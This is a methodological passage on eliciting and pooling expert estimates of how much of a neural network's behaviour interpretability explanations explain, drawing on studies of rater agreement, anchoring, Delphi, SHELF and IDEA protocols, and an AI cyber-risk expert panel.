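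Agreement within one point is weak evidence because it is easy to reach by accident. Imagine raters who ignore the explanations and choose 3 a quarter of the time, 4 half the time and 5 a quarter of the time. Two of them differ by more than a point only when one chooses 3 and the other 5, which has a probability of

2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 12.5%

They would therefore be within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, more often than the real raters were. However, the correlation could be low even if the raters judged well. The average score was close to 4 for both networks, and if all the explanations were about equally good, the raters had few differences to agree on.

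In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues also report low agreement between individuals. They had 167 online participants rate 85 explanations of how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. Participants rated accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction separately, but a single underlying score captured 74.1% of the variation in the five ratings. Good explanations may be good in every way, or people may call an explanation accurate when they find it satisfying. The participants were not interpretability specialists and the models were built from decision trees, so the study is only suggestive evidence about experts on neural networks.

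### Judging claims and labels

In a narrower task, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models place 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on a three-rung ladder: correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The models placed each claim twice, once for the evidence that the paper's method can provide and once for what its wording asserts. They also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

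| What the models judged | Krippendorff's alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the method can provide | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| What the wording asserts | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Their own confidence | 0.11 | 5.9% |

The models disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. DeepSeek V3 found that the wording went further than the evidence in 34.4% of claims, and Mistral Large in 65.6%. The share also depended on the procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 put it at 53.5% when working interactively under human oversight and at 41.9% when following a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues stress that the models learned from overlapping texts and could share the same mistakes, so their agreement is a check on consistency and doesn't prove they were right.

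Kim and colleagues studied experts on a task much closer to estimating how much of a network researchers have explained. Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability each took a small sample of 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model, and labelled each feature by hand as well explained or as one of four types of failure. A classifier then extended the labels to the remaining features. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 33 features received a final hand label from more than one expert, so these values probably rest on few cases.

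The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from features that respond to no coherent pattern. An organiser could subtract this difference from a set of ratings. But when experts estimate the share explained, a stricter expert reports a lower share because she sets a higher threshold for what counts as explained, and an organiser can't correct her figure without deciding which threshold is right.

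The three experts' final totals were nonetheless close, with 51%, 46% and 45% of features well explained. This closeness doesn't show that the estimate is reliable, because the classifier had assigned nearly all the labels. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set that one of them had made with the help of an AI model, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. The experts' hand labels scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23–0.29. The reference set reflects one person's reading of the categories, so the scores measure only agreement with that reading. But even without the reference set, there are large disagreements behind the similar overall totals. For example, the experts' totals for one kind of failure, in which the label misses a surface pattern such as a shared prefix, were 70, 1,187 and 820.

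### Explanation before estimate

The cheapest precaution for an organiser is to ask for a written explanation before asking for a number. Each expert would set out how the network produces a few named behaviours, step by step, and mark the steps she can't fill in. The organiser should choose the behaviours at random, because experts left to choose for themselves are likely to pick the ones they know best. Rozenblit and Keil's question about the helicopter also has a natural counterpart, which is to ask what would happen to the output if someone ablated a particular head. (Researchers can then run the experiment and check the prediction.)

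Experts should write their explanations before they see anyone else's. One of the three experts in Kim and colleagues' study read the automatically generated explanations before looking at the examples that activated a feature, and later reversed three labels as a result. The two who studied the examples first didn't show this effect.

The estimate experts make after writing an explanation is better informed, but it may be too low, given what Meyers and colleagues found about unrelated topics. An organiser could measure the effect by having a randomly chosen half of the panel estimate before writing their explanations. If the two halves differ by a factor of three, for instance, readers need to know that before relying on either figure.

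An organiser also should not treat confidence as evidence of accuracy. In Joshi and colleagues' exercise, Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek V3 reported 4.09. Yet Gemini judged that 63.4% of the claims went further than their evidence, almost twice the share DeepSeek found in the same claims, so at least one of them was badly wrong. Human experts tend to be overconfident too, giving ranges for unknown quantities that are too narrow.

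### Judging narrow claims

Experts may still judge particular claims much better than their overall understanding. For example, a researcher may know very well whether ablating a certain head in GPT-2 Small will make "Mary" less likely, but have no idea what share of the model she understands. Rozenblit and Keil's results support this, since people were far better at judging whether they knew a fact or a procedure than whether they could explain a mechanism. The language models in Joshi and colleagues' study likewise agreed most about what a method can show, where they had an explicit rule.

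Narrow questions can still be hard. Kim and colleagues' experts disagreed fairly often about whether a label fits a feature, which is about as narrow as an interpretability question gets. Someone also has to combine many narrow answers into one figure, which doesn't work for shares of loss because the parts of a network depend on one another.

An expert can estimate the share of behaviours that have been explained without having to say how much of the network she thinks she understands. Suppose an organiser draws 50 behaviours at random from an agreed list, and the expert gives, for each one, the probability that the best current explanation correctly predicts the result of a specified ablation. The average of her 50 probabilities estimates the share of the list for which researchers can make such predictions.

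## Turning one expert's judgement into a distribution

The average of an expert's 50 probabilities doesn't show how far off she thinks that average could be. To get a distribution from her, an organiser has to write a question that can be read only one way, ask it in a form that people can answer, and fit a curve to the few numbers she gives.

### A question with one reading

In 2026 the research group CaML posted polls about AI alignment on the Effective Altruism Forum, after a panel of 15 alignment researchers had taken the survey. One reader wanted to take part but wrote that he didn't know how to answer. To judge the claim that benchmarks will become useless, for instance, he needed to know whether it meant 90%, 99% or 99.9% of benchmarks, whether these were current or future ones, and how useless they had to be. He said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement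 depending on the definitions. Another commenter changed an answer considerably after learning what the organisers had meant.

The first reader suggested making each question clear enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site where questions come with rules for settling them. An organiser replied that clarifying the questions further could make the survey less accessible. That concern is fair for a poll meant to take less than five minutes, but not for a panel whose members have agreed to spend days on the task.

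A question about the share explained has to fix the model, the inputs, the explanations admitted, the baseline and the date. An organiser might write:

> A specified ablation changes the next word of model M, as released on 1 September 2026, on some of the prompts in its September log. If 1,000 of those prompts were drawn at random, on what percentage would a team using explanations published by 30 September, each at most one page long, name the new word correctly and a second team without the explanations name it incorrectly?

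The second team is the baseline, so the explanations get no credit for words that anyone could guess. The page limit excludes explanations that include half the network. Without the date, an expert answering in March might count work that a colleague who answered in October had never seen.

The question asks for a count of prompts because people find counts easier to judge than complicated quantities. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) advises organisers to ask about simple things that experts could observe, and to avoid asking for ratios directly. Loss recovered is a ratio, but researchers can measure the full loss and the baseline loss. An organiser therefore need only ask the expert for the loss with the explanation in place, and then calculate the ratio.

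The people who would carry out the measurement are well placed to find gaps in a question's wording. For a study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had the agencies that collect the reef data review the 14 questions for clarity (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*). For a neural network, the reviewers would be the researchers who run the ablations.

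Even with clear wording, an expert can mistake variation for uncertainty, as Bojke and colleagues warn. Explanations may work perfectly on some prompts and fail completely on others, so she might answer "anywhere from 0% to 100%". That range describes how the prompts differ, but she may be almost certain that the overall percentage is near 10%. The organiser can ask her to imagine the single percentage the researchers will record after the test, and to say how uncertain she is about it.

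### Splitting the question into classes

A single percentage for all 1,000 prompts is hard to judge, since the prompts might include requests for facts, long chains of reasoning and attempts to obtain malware. Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines for expert elicitation and found that they all agreed on only a few points. One was that organisers should break a difficult quantity into simpler ones, though almost all the choices about how to run an elicitation had little experimental evidence to support them.

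Suppose an expert's best estimates are 20% for recalling facts, 5% for reasoning in several steps and 1% for deciding whether to refuse a request. If these classes make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the prompts, the overall share is

0.70 × 20% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 1% = 15.3%

With equal weights it is

(20% + 5% + 1%) / 3 = 8.7%

Adding is valid here, unlike with the parts of a network, because each prompt belongs to exactly one class. For loss recovered, the organiser would also have to multiply each class's frequency by the gap between its baseline loss and its full loss. If the gaps were 2, 4 and 8, the weights would become 50%, 36% and 14%, and the overall share would be 11.9%.

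Splitting a judgement into smaller estimates also has drawbacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They found that smaller pieces are easier to estimate and show which step matters most. But a list of specific pathways always misses some, whereas an expert making a broad judgement may allow for them without naming them. Experts can also imagine different mechanisms behind the same narrow question, so their combined answers may not form a coherent scenario. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

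An organiser who splits prompts into classes can cover every prompt by including a class for everything else. The workload is harder to avoid, since with 20 classes and three quantiles for each, every expert must give 60 numbers.

To combine the classes, the organiser usually has a computer draw a possible value for each class, take the weighted sum, and repeat this thousands of times. Taking a weighted sum of the 5% quantiles instead would assume that every class turns out badly at once. The result depends on whether the expert's doubts are linked. If the standard deviations for the three classes are 8, 3 and 1 percentage points, the equally weighted total has a standard deviation of 2.9 points when the doubts are independent and 4.0 when they rise and fall together. An expert who suspects that ablations are misleading will probably doubt the figures for all three classes, so assuming independence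 would understate her uncertainty.

### Who should choose the weights

The 15.3% and the 8.7% come from the same three estimates and differ only in their weights, so we can't choose between them by learning more about the network. Frequency weights suit someone who wants to know how much of the model's everyday output researchers can explain. An official worried about dangerous requests might give 60% of the weight to refusals, 30% to reasoning and 10% to facts, which lowers the explained share to 4.1%.

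The person who will use the figure should choose the weights. Interpretability researchers have no special authority on how much refusing a request matters compared with recalling the capital of Texas, and a researcher who studies factual recall would benefit from a heavy weight on facts. If that person wants to weight behaviours by frequency, the developer can count the prompts in its logs, so no one has to judge the weights. Relatedly, Bojke and colleagues require an elicitation to give information relevant to the decision at hand.

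The user should also fix the weights before the experts answer, so that nobody can choose weights to get the total they want. Organisers should publish the estimate for each class along with the total, so that readers with other priorities can apply their own weights.

### Quantiles, counters and four steps

The most direct method is to ask for the quantiles, with the 5% and 95% values first and the 50% value last. To check the 5% value, the expert can imagine two bets with the same prize. One pays if the true share is below her value, and the other pays if she draws the only red ball from a bag of 20. If she prefers the first bet, her value is too high.

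The outer quantiles need the most care. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. It also cites evidence that people give better ranges when asked about the lower and upper ends separately.

Another method is to divide the scale into bins and have the expert distribute counters among them. For the European Food Safety Authority's *Dietary reference values for sodium*, experts had 20 counters, each worth 5% probability. An expert who put four counters in the bin from 6 to 7 gave a 20% chance that the true value was in that range.

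Researchers disagree about whether bins make people less overconfident. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reported that they do, because the ranges implied by people's bins were wider than the ranges they gave directly. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the layout prompts some people to put probability in bins they consider impossible. In ten studies, people predicted American football results or other participants' preferences. Some of them also spread probability over bins, and everyone then reported their confidence in the same way. Using the bins sometimes made no difference but, contrary to what Hu and Simmons had expected, usually made people more confident in their original predictions, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed.

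Hu and Simmons found a problem for every method that relies on ranges. When they offered people a small bet on their own predictions, the width of the 90% range people had given was almost unrelated to whether they took the bet (the correlation was −0.05). People's ratings of their own confidence predicted it better, with correlations of 0.28. The participants were members of the public, so interpretability researchers might react differently.

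In the four-step question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, her best guess, and then her confidence that the range contains the truth. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three small studies of this method with specialists in public health and ecology. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but two of the studies suggested that the method improves on asking for a range at a set confidence level.

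Experts choose different confidence levels, so the organiser has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. Mandel and colleagues give the usual formula for the lower end,

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S / C

where B is the best guess, L the lowest value, C the expert's stated confidence and S the confidence that the organiser wants. The upper end works the same way. Suppose an expert's lowest value is 8%, her highest 44% and her best guess 20%, and she is 72% confident in the range. To get a 90% range, the organiser multiplies both distances from the best guess by 90/72 = 1.25, which gives a range of 5% to 50%.

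That formula probably widens the range too little. On a bell-shaped curve, the middle 90% is about 1.52 times as wide as the middle 72%, so the range would be 1.7% to 56.5%. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a lower end of −1% for an expert with a best guess of 5%, a lowest value of 1% and 60% confidence. The organiser should therefore show every rescaled range to the expert and ask whether she accepts it.

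None of the three methods is clearly the most accurate. In an experiment by Bojke and colleagues, participants learned about an invented medical problem from simulated data, so the researchers could compare each answer with what the data implied. Quantiles and counters did equally well. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016), prostate cancer specialists used both counters and a method that starts from the lowest, highest and most likely values. Five of the seven preferred the second method, and one said it made them think more carefully. For a share that may be close to zero, quantiles have a practical advantage because the expert can give values as small as needed.

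### Anchors, categories and small numbers

People's estimates drift towards numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

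A panel on interpretability would have more tempting anchors than a number from a wheel. If the briefing mentions that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts, experts may start from 25%, although that figure measures something else. Hemming and colleagues included past data only where it was public and necessary to clarify a question, whereas Murray and colleagues gave their experts as much background as possible, including historical frequencies. Background information can anchor experts, but withholding it can leave them unaware of relevant evidence. An organiser can collect a first estimate before sharing any figures, then let the experts revise it and record both answers.

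Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would accept false probabilities. They asked a cybersecurity specialist to review 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with many real cases to compare against.

Experts may also anchor on their own best guess, which is why many protocols ask for the lowest and highest values first. Mandel and colleagues tested the order in three experiments with members of the public. It made no significant difference to the width of the ranges in any of them. In the first, the ranges were 42.0 points wide on average when the best guess came first and 42.7 when it came last. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, though eight of the nine tests found no significant effect. Asking for the ends first adds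 no work if the organiser needs them anyway, but it is not much of a remedy. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* tests a computer tool that works out a range from a person's choices, without asking for any estimate directly. In its four experiments, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight other methods.

The way an organiser divides the scale also affects an expert's probabilities. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's probabilities lean towards an even spread over whatever categories they see. For example, people asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to start from a probability of one half, because they think of two outcomes. If they are asked which day will be hottest, they tend to start from one seventh for each day. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of the 2003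 study behind this finding, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of real belief and an even spread. In simple notation,

stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × (1 / K)

where K is the number of categories and λ is the weight on the even spread. Take an expert who is certain that the share explained is below 50%, and suppose that λ is 0.2. With ten equal bins, five are above 50%, so she would put 0.2 × 5/10 = 10% of her probability there. With bins divided at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, only one of the seven is above 50%, and the figure falls to 3%. An expert with no opinion at all, who spread her counters evenly, would have a median of 50% with the first layout and 7.5% with the second.

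An organiser can reduce the effect by asking each expert for her range before drawing the bins, or measure it by giving each random half of the panel a different bin layout. Asking for quantiles avoids listing categories. The effect is another reason not to let experts choose the weights for classes of behaviour, since people who see three classes may drift towards giving each a third of the weight.

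Small shares create a rounding problem. With 20 counters, an expert can't express a probability between 0% and 5%. With ten equal bins, an expert who is 90% sure that the share is below 10% will put 18 of her 20 counters in the first bin, and the organiser won't learn whether she has 1% or 9% in mind. An expert who has to answer in whole percentages must round a share of 0.4% to 0%.

Rounding like this may hardly change the total. If the expert's 1% for refusals became 0%, the frequency-weighted share would fall only from 15.3% to 15.25%. But 0% would mean that researchers can explain nothing about refusals, and an official may care about the difference between that and 1%. The organiser can instead ask for counts out of, say, 10,000 prompts, and ask separately for the probability that the count is exactly zero.

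### Three experts and their curves

Three hypothetical experts, A, B and C, answer the question about model M by giving quantiles directly. A thinks most published explanations will fail on prompts their authors didn't choose. C works on factual recall and expects the explanations to transfer well. B's view is between theirs, and B is less sure than A.

| Expert | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile |
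|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The organiser needs a full curve to calculate anything between or beyond these values. An ordinary bell curve is unsuitable because it extends below 0% and above 100%. The usual choice for a proportion is the beta distribution, which Murray and colleagues use for probabilities because it rules out impossible values and can lean strongly to either side. Its height at a share x is proportional to

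xᵃ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

where x runs from 0 to 1. The numbers a and b set the shape. If both are 1, the curve is flat; if both grow in proportion, it narrows around its average, a / (a + b). To fit the curve, a computer tries values of a and b until the curve's probabilities are as close as possible to the expert's, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences.

A beta distribution with a = 3 and b = 6 fits C's answers closely. Its quantiles are 11%, 32% and 60%, and C gave 10%, 30% and 60%. B's answers are harder to fit. With a = 3 and b = 15, the chance of a share below 5% is 5%, which matches B's answer, but the chance of a share above 40% is only 1.2%, and B gave 5%. With a = 2 and b = 10, the chance of a share above 40% rises to 3%, but the chance of one below 5% doubles to 10%. The beta distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three quantiles.

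A bell curve fitted to the log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), matches these experts' answers better and also keeps the share between 0% and 100%. It reproduces A's three answers almost exactly, and gives 4.7%, 15% and 38.6% for B and 10.4%, 30% and 61.2% for C. It can't handle a quantile of exactly zero, because zero has no log-odds. Neither curve would suit loss recovered, which can be negative.

The choice of curve matters most beyond the outer quantiles. When fitted to B's answers, the log-odds curve gives a chance of about 1 in 360 that the share is above 60%, while the beta curve with a = 3 and b = 15 gives about 1 in 17,500. B never gave an opinion about 60%, so neither number is B's judgement. If a decision depends on such a value, the organiser should ask the expert about it.

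With the four-step question, the organiser also has to know whether the expert's best guess is her most likely value, her median or her average. On the beta curve with a = 2 and b = 10, these are 10%, 14.8% and 16.7% respectively. An organiser who treats the most likely value as the median would shift the whole curve downwards.

Showing experts their fitted curves catches some of these mistakes. Grigore and colleagues fitted a beta distribution during each interview, asked whether it matched the expert's belief, and let the expert revise their answers. A and C might both approve their curves and still disagree sharply, since A sees only a 5% chance that the share is above 12% and C sees only a 5% chance that it is below 10%.

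## Combining the judgements of several experts

An organiser who has asked A, B and C about model M has three distributions that barely overlap, but whoever commissioned the study wants one. She can have the experts talk until they agree on a single distribution, or combine their separate answers with a formula. Most procedures do some of both. They differ in how much the experts learn about one another's answers, and in whether the final distribution comes from the experts or from the formula.

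### What happens in each round

The oldest procedure is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In the first round, each expert reads the same briefing and sends in estimates with written reasons, without contact with the others. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the estimates agree, where they differ and the reasons given for outlying estimates. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

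Anonymity protects a junior researcher from having to contradict a famous one. But experts who only read summaries may never find out that they have been answering different questions.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) combines judgements through discussion. The experts first write down their quantiles privately. The facilitator then shows everyone the fitted curves, the experts explain their reasons to each other, and the group agrees on one distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the distribution need not match any expert's own beliefs. Expert A could still think that the share is about 5%, and expert C that it is about 30%, while both accept that such an observer would take each view seriously. The group can therefore agree without anyone changing their mind, but it has to produce a distribution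 by the end of the session, and a persistent member can pressure the others into giving in.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to run the IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for clinical trials in rare diseases. Each expert first answers alone, using the four-step question. An analyst charts the answers without names, and the facilitator asks the group why the answers differ. The experts then answer again, alone, and the analyst uses a formula to combine only these second answers. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, and expect preparation to take two weeks to four months and the elicitation two to six weeks.

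They chose IDEA over SHELF because SHELF requires a face-to-face meeting, which is expensive when the experts live in different countries. In their experience, 15 minutes of discussion is generally enough for two quantities. But their experts were doctors estimating how many patients out of 100 would recover or relapse, and doctors mostly agree on what "recover" and "relapse" mean. A panel on interpretability would probably need much longer.

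### What discussion changes

The best evidence here that discussion helps is the Great Barrier Reef study by Hemming and colleagues, because its participants' judgements could be checked against measurements that reef agencies made later. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, which discussed the questions by email over ten days. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' judgements, and both individual and group judgements improved after the discussion.

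The participants' comments show how this happened. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow on a particular reef, and the answer turned out to be 0.14. One participant had written 60 by mistake and corrected it to 0.6. Another, who had misremembered where the reef was, cut their best guess to 4, still nearly 30 times too high. A third pointed out that the previous year's count, 0.05, was on a public website. These are corrections of fact, and an average of the first answers would have included all the mistakes.

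Discussion also revealed that two of the 14 questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies had checked the wording. This ambiguity appeared to explain much of the variation in the answers. The facilitator clarified both questions before the second round, so some of the experts' disagreement could disappear without anyone learning more about the reef.

Predicting which published research findings will replicate is a task closer to interpretability. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA helps groups make these predictions accurately by having them examine together how transparent and robust each finding is. Judging whether a published explanation works on prompts its authors didn't choose would be a similar task.

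Answers can also converge for bad reasons, as when people defer to a majority or dissenters lose patience and leave. Hemming and colleagues guarded against the effect of dropouts by comparing group averages for the same 58 people in both rounds. They also criticise two large international bodies, on nature conservation and on climate change, for recommending that expert groups reach consensus with little or no advice on how to do so. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to pick out emerging issues, sought agreement only on what the terms meant. Its organisers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

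A well-documented case of false agreement comes from language models playing the part of experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave five simulated experts, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a question about the average ransom that criminals collect in a successful cyberattack. The briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and said that 30% of victims pay. The question was supposed to be about the first figure. Four of the five instead started from the product,

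0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

and gave estimates of $170,000 to $180,000 for the least capable AI assistance. The fifth read the question correctly and gave $575,000. The summary after the first round reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert was notably higher. The fifth panellist then cut its estimate to $275,000, with the explanation "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom."

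The panel's estimates ended up closer together and further from the right answer. In a second panel, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the one panellist with the correct reading kept its estimate and wrote that the others were probably confusing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The reason for the gap was the useful information, and the average alone did not show it. An organiser can ask everyone who changes an estimate which fact or argument led to the change, and can publish the first-round answers beside the final ones. If most panellists who changed their estimates cite only the group average, the narrower spread is not evidence of greater knowledge.

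### Who is on the panel

The people who know best how much of a network's behaviour published explanations cover are mostly the people who wrote them. Even an honest expert's estimate can be biased by having spent three years on sparse autoencoders, or by being a prominent critic of them. Jiang and colleagues advise recruiting experts who are not involved in the trial in question. This is usually practical for a disease, because other doctors treat it, but excluding everyone who uses interpretability methods would leave few people able to answer.

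The choice matters a great deal when the panel is small. The medians of A, B and C average 16.7%. If the organiser had recruited B and two people who think like C, the average would be

(15% + 30% + 30%) / 3 = 25%

With B and two people who think like A, the result would be 8.3%, so the choice of experts alone can change the result by a factor of three.

More experts don't solve the problem if they share the same mistakes. Suppose that all the experts are about equally accurate, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n experts is then only as accurate as the average of

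n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

experts whose errors are unrelated. With ρ = 0.5, nine experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth less than two. Interpretability researchers could easily have correlated errors, since they read the same papers, use the same tools and in many cases have worked for the same few employers. If ablations systematically mislead, they will mislead most of the panel in the same direction.

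This is a practical reason for the common advice, repeated in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, to consult diverse groups whose members can cross-examine each other's reasoning. For model M, an organiser might reserve some places for people who develop the methods, some for sceptics who know the methods well, and some for people who rely on the results, such as safety evaluators. Neuroscientists and people who reverse-engineer software also have relevant experience of explaining systems they did not build. The organiser could excuse experts from judging the class of behaviour they work on, and report the estimates of developers and sceptics both separately and together.

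Reputation is a poor guide to who will estimate well. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which neither publication records nor years of experience predicted accuracy. Asking for nominations also introduces bias. Participants in Hemming and colleagues' study recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts on the reef. When they recommended non-experts who might have useful insight, they named almost as many women as men.

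Willingness to take part also affects who is on the panel, because people with strong opinions may be the most eager to give them. One rare-disease trial dealt with this by choosing experts at random from those eligible. Jiang and colleagues suggest at least recording why people decline. If several researchers refused because they thought the share of behaviour explained was meaningless, that would be worth reporting alongside the panel's estimate.

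### Two ways to pool

The simplest formula averages the experts' quantiles. The organiser adds up the three 5% quantiles and divides by three, then does the same for the medians and the 95% quantiles:

(2 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5.7

(5 + 15 + 30) / 3 = 16.7

(12 + 40 + 60) / 3 = 37.3

A linear pool averages probabilities instead. For any share x, the organiser takes each expert's probability that the true share is below x, and averages the three:

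F(x) = (F_A(x) + F_B(x) + F_C(x)) / 3

She then finds the values of x at which F reaches 5%, 50% and 95%, which requires a complete curve for each expert. The simplest method is to draw straight lines between each expert's quantiles and assume that the share lies between 0% and 66%, where 66% is slightly above the highest value anyone gave. Alternatively, she can use the log-odds curves already fitted to the three experts.

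| Rule | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 5.7% | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| Equal linear pool, straight lines | 2.4% | 13.3% | 55.4% |
| Equal linear pool, log-odds curves | 2.8% | 13.4% | 50.4% |

The rules differ most at the upper end. Quantile averaging gives a 5% chance that the share is above 37.3%. On the straight-line curves, A puts that chance at about 3%, B at 10% and C at 39%, and averaging these probabilities gives about 17%. The choice of curve also matters, but much less than the choice of rule.

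Quantile averaging hides disagreement because the width of the combined range is the average width of the experts' ranges, however far apart those ranges are. If C raised all three answers by 30 points, to 40%, 60% and 90%, C's range would no longer overlap A's, but the averaged range would move up by ten points and still be 31.7 points wide. If one expert is sure that the share is about 2% and another is sure that it is about 62%, averaging their quantiles gives a narrow range around 32%, a value that both consider impossible. A linear pool would give one peak near 2% and another near 62%.

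Linear pooling can err in the other direction, because the pool would generally be too wide if every expert were perfectly calibrated. Experts tend to be overconfident, however, so some widening usually helps. Jiang and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, noting that IDEA recommends quantile averaging, which is easy to calculate and explain, but that linear pooling may perform better. The linear pool is the better default for the share explained, because the size of the disagreement is one of the main things a reader needs to know. Both rules here count every expert equally, though organisers can instead give more weight to those who do well on test questions. The individual curves should appear next to the pooled one in any case, since a wide pool could come from three uncertain experts or from three confident ones who disagree.

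Neither rule helps if the experts have answered different questions. Suppose C overlooked the second team in the question about model M, and estimated how often a team with the explanations names the new word correctly, whether or not a team without them would too. A third of the pool's probability would then describe a different quantity. Giving C less weight would reduce the error without correcting it, and taking the median would only hide it. Similarly, the ransom panel's average of $254,000 was neither the average payment nor the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz fixed this by asking again with clearer wording, and all ten simulated experts then gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000.

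### Nine experts on ransomware

AI risk researchers have already tried much of this on a question whose answer, like ours, nobody can look up. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and took one, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, to a panel of human experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

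The experts worked through two IDEA rounds, with an online workshop in between. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, led the discussion. The risk model had ten quantities, some of them probabilities and others counts or amounts of money. The experts estimated each one for five levels of AI capability, defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. Each of these 50 estimates used the four-step question, so two full rounds would require 400 numbers from every expert, plus written reasons. To limit a workload that took weeks or months, Murray and colleagues did not ask about probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI.

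The answers varied much more for counts and amounts of money than for probabilities. For counts and amounts, the variation also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may partly reflect real uncertainty about advanced AI, and partly the fact that a probability can't exceed 1. The share explained can't exceed 1 either, and most estimates of it are likely to be near zero. Two experts' estimates of 0.4% and 4% would look close together on a chart in percentage points, although they differ by a factor of ten.

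Some experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. If all the experts have seen the same evidence, one whose best guess is far from the others' should normally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured this as the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8 for individual experts and averaged 0.38. It measures consistency with the group, which could itself be wrong. Some experts also made simpler mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline and estimated that a quantity would be a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability.

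Lorenz and Fritz later calculated that the spread among the human experts fell by about a quarter between the rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55 on their measure. Nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from learning and how much from deference.

Murray and colleagues pooled the results with an equal linear pool, and added a refinement that matters whenever experts estimate several quantities. Their computer picked one expert at random, drew values for all the quantities from that expert's distributions, calculated the total risk, and repeated the process many times. It never mixed one expert's view of the first step with another's view of the second. To see why, take an attack with two steps. One expert gives each step a 90% chance of success, and the other gives each step 10%. The first thinks that the whole attack succeeds 81% of the time and the second 1%, which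 averages 41%. If the organiser averaged each step first, she would get

0.50 × 0.50 = 25%

The organiser should also keep each expert's answers together when she adds up classes of behaviour. If she mixed answers from different experts, the average of a weighted sum would stay the same, but the total would look too certain, as it would if she treated one expert's doubts as independent of each other.

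The team published its numbers so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree, and advised against using the exact figures for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, describes two obstacles that would also face a panel on interpretability. Few people combine deep knowledge of a risk with enough knowledge of AI, and the workshop's participants thought that meaningful estimates need both. General forecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody has shown that they can handle questions this technical.

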